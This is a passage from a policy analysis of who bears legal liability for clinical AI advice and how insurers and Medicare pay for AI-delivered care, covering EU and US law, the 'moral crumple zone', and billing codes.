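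The act gives medical directors only a limited shield. The director oversees safety protocols and escalation, but holding the post doesn't "by itself" amount to treating each patient or make the director automatically liable for the AI's output. That wording seems to allow a suit over the director's own carelessness, such as approving a protocol that omits questions about vomiting. The AMA's principle would lead to a similar result. The act and the principle conflict more over the cap, because a developer has as much authority and knowledge during the provisional period as after it.

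### New rules for developers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A patient must show that a defect caused an injury, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company also remains liable for defects in updates it controls, and can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

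National malpractice law still covers doctors' own mistakes. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so European law now treats the maker of a faulty AI more strictly than the doctor who relies on it.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if it passes, it may not help the woman, because a patient who uses the AI might not count as a third party.

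### Blame for following the AI and for ignoring it

For now, a physician who works with an AI can be sued for following its bad advice or for rejecting its good advice. Either way, the patient's lawyer will ask her to justify the decision, and if she rejected the advice, the software will have kept a record. In a 2024 brief on state policy, the AMA already raised the issue of liability both for using AI and for not using it.

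The two risks are probably unequal. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly three quarters sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with a little over half if there was no AI and about half if the AI had missed it too. Mock jurors reading a short summary may differ from a real jury, but a radiologist who knew these results would have good reason to agree with the AI when in doubt. She would then wrongly override it less often, but she would also be less useful for catching its errors.

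Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In the best-known example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

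That driver could at least have watched the road, but some clinical supervisors can't check the relevant facts at all. The AMA's examples, as Bettelheim reports them, include a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician has no way to verify. Blaming her does nothing to prevent the next error. In a case like that, requiring human approval mainly protects the developer and the hospital, which can use her signature to shield themselves from liability.

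### What insurers pay for

Payment rules also keep physicians involved. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports Emanuel and colleagues' view that there is no reimbursement category for care without a clinician. This is true of most care, but not of retinal screening, which has had its own billing code for "autonomous analysis and report" since 2021. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, has paid roughly $40 to $50 per test.

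Medicare builds most such fees from the professional's work, the costs of running the practice and malpractice insurance. The retinal code includes no physician work, so Medicare can price a decision that no professional makes. But the clinic buys the software and bills for the test, and the AI company can't enrol in Medicare as a practitioner. The test is also easy to define and count, unlike a year of blood pressure management by an AI.

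Medicare pays much more for some assistive software than for autonomous retinal software. For example, it pays around $1,000 for an analysis that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The two products have very different costs and uses, so physician interpretation doesn't explain the higher payment. The American Medical Association owns the billing codes, which gives it some influence over what insurers can easily pay for, but its panel did create the code for the retinal software.

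Medicare pays a clinic roughly $90 for a routine appointment with a physician, and nothing if an AI handles the same problem alone. If AI helps the physician see three more patients a day, the clinic can bill for all three. A clinic paid by the visit will therefore prefer AI as an assistant even if AI alone gives better care.

Renewals are different because clinics usually get no separate payment for them, so an AI that saves a physician five unpaid minutes is worth having without a billing code. A health system that receives a fixed sum per patient and keeps what it saves can also benefit from AI without one. Medicare is testing payment for results in chronic disease through a programme called ACCESS, which it scheduled to begin in July 2026. Participants can use AI heavily, but they must be enrolled providers and name a physician as clinical director.

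The Cicero act would bar insurers from refusing a covered, medically necessary service solely because a licensed AI delivered it. This is weaker than the "mandated private coverage" that the Cicero Institute advertises to investors. The act sets no minimum price, so an insurer could offer as little as a dollar. Federal law also largely prevents states from regulating self-funded plans, which cover most Americans insured through work.

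The federal government pays at least half of most costs in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, but under the act a state would pay for AI care entirely from its own funds until federal officials approved it. If a clinician charges $70 and an AI charges $40, the state pays at most $35 for the clinician and the full $40 for the AI. The state would save money only if the AI charged less than half as much as the clinician.

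Under the act, AI providers would normally receive a fixed sum per patient or payment for good results. They could charge a fee for each service only if the alternatives were impractical. This removes the financial incentive to order needless tests. But if the company has to pay for a physician each time its AI escalates a case, a fixed sum rewards it for escalating less. Asking the woman about vomiting might lead to a phone call with a physician that costs more than the company earns from her in a month. The company's main financial reason to ask anyway is that it might have to pay for her two weeks in hospital, and a low damages cap would weaken that reason.
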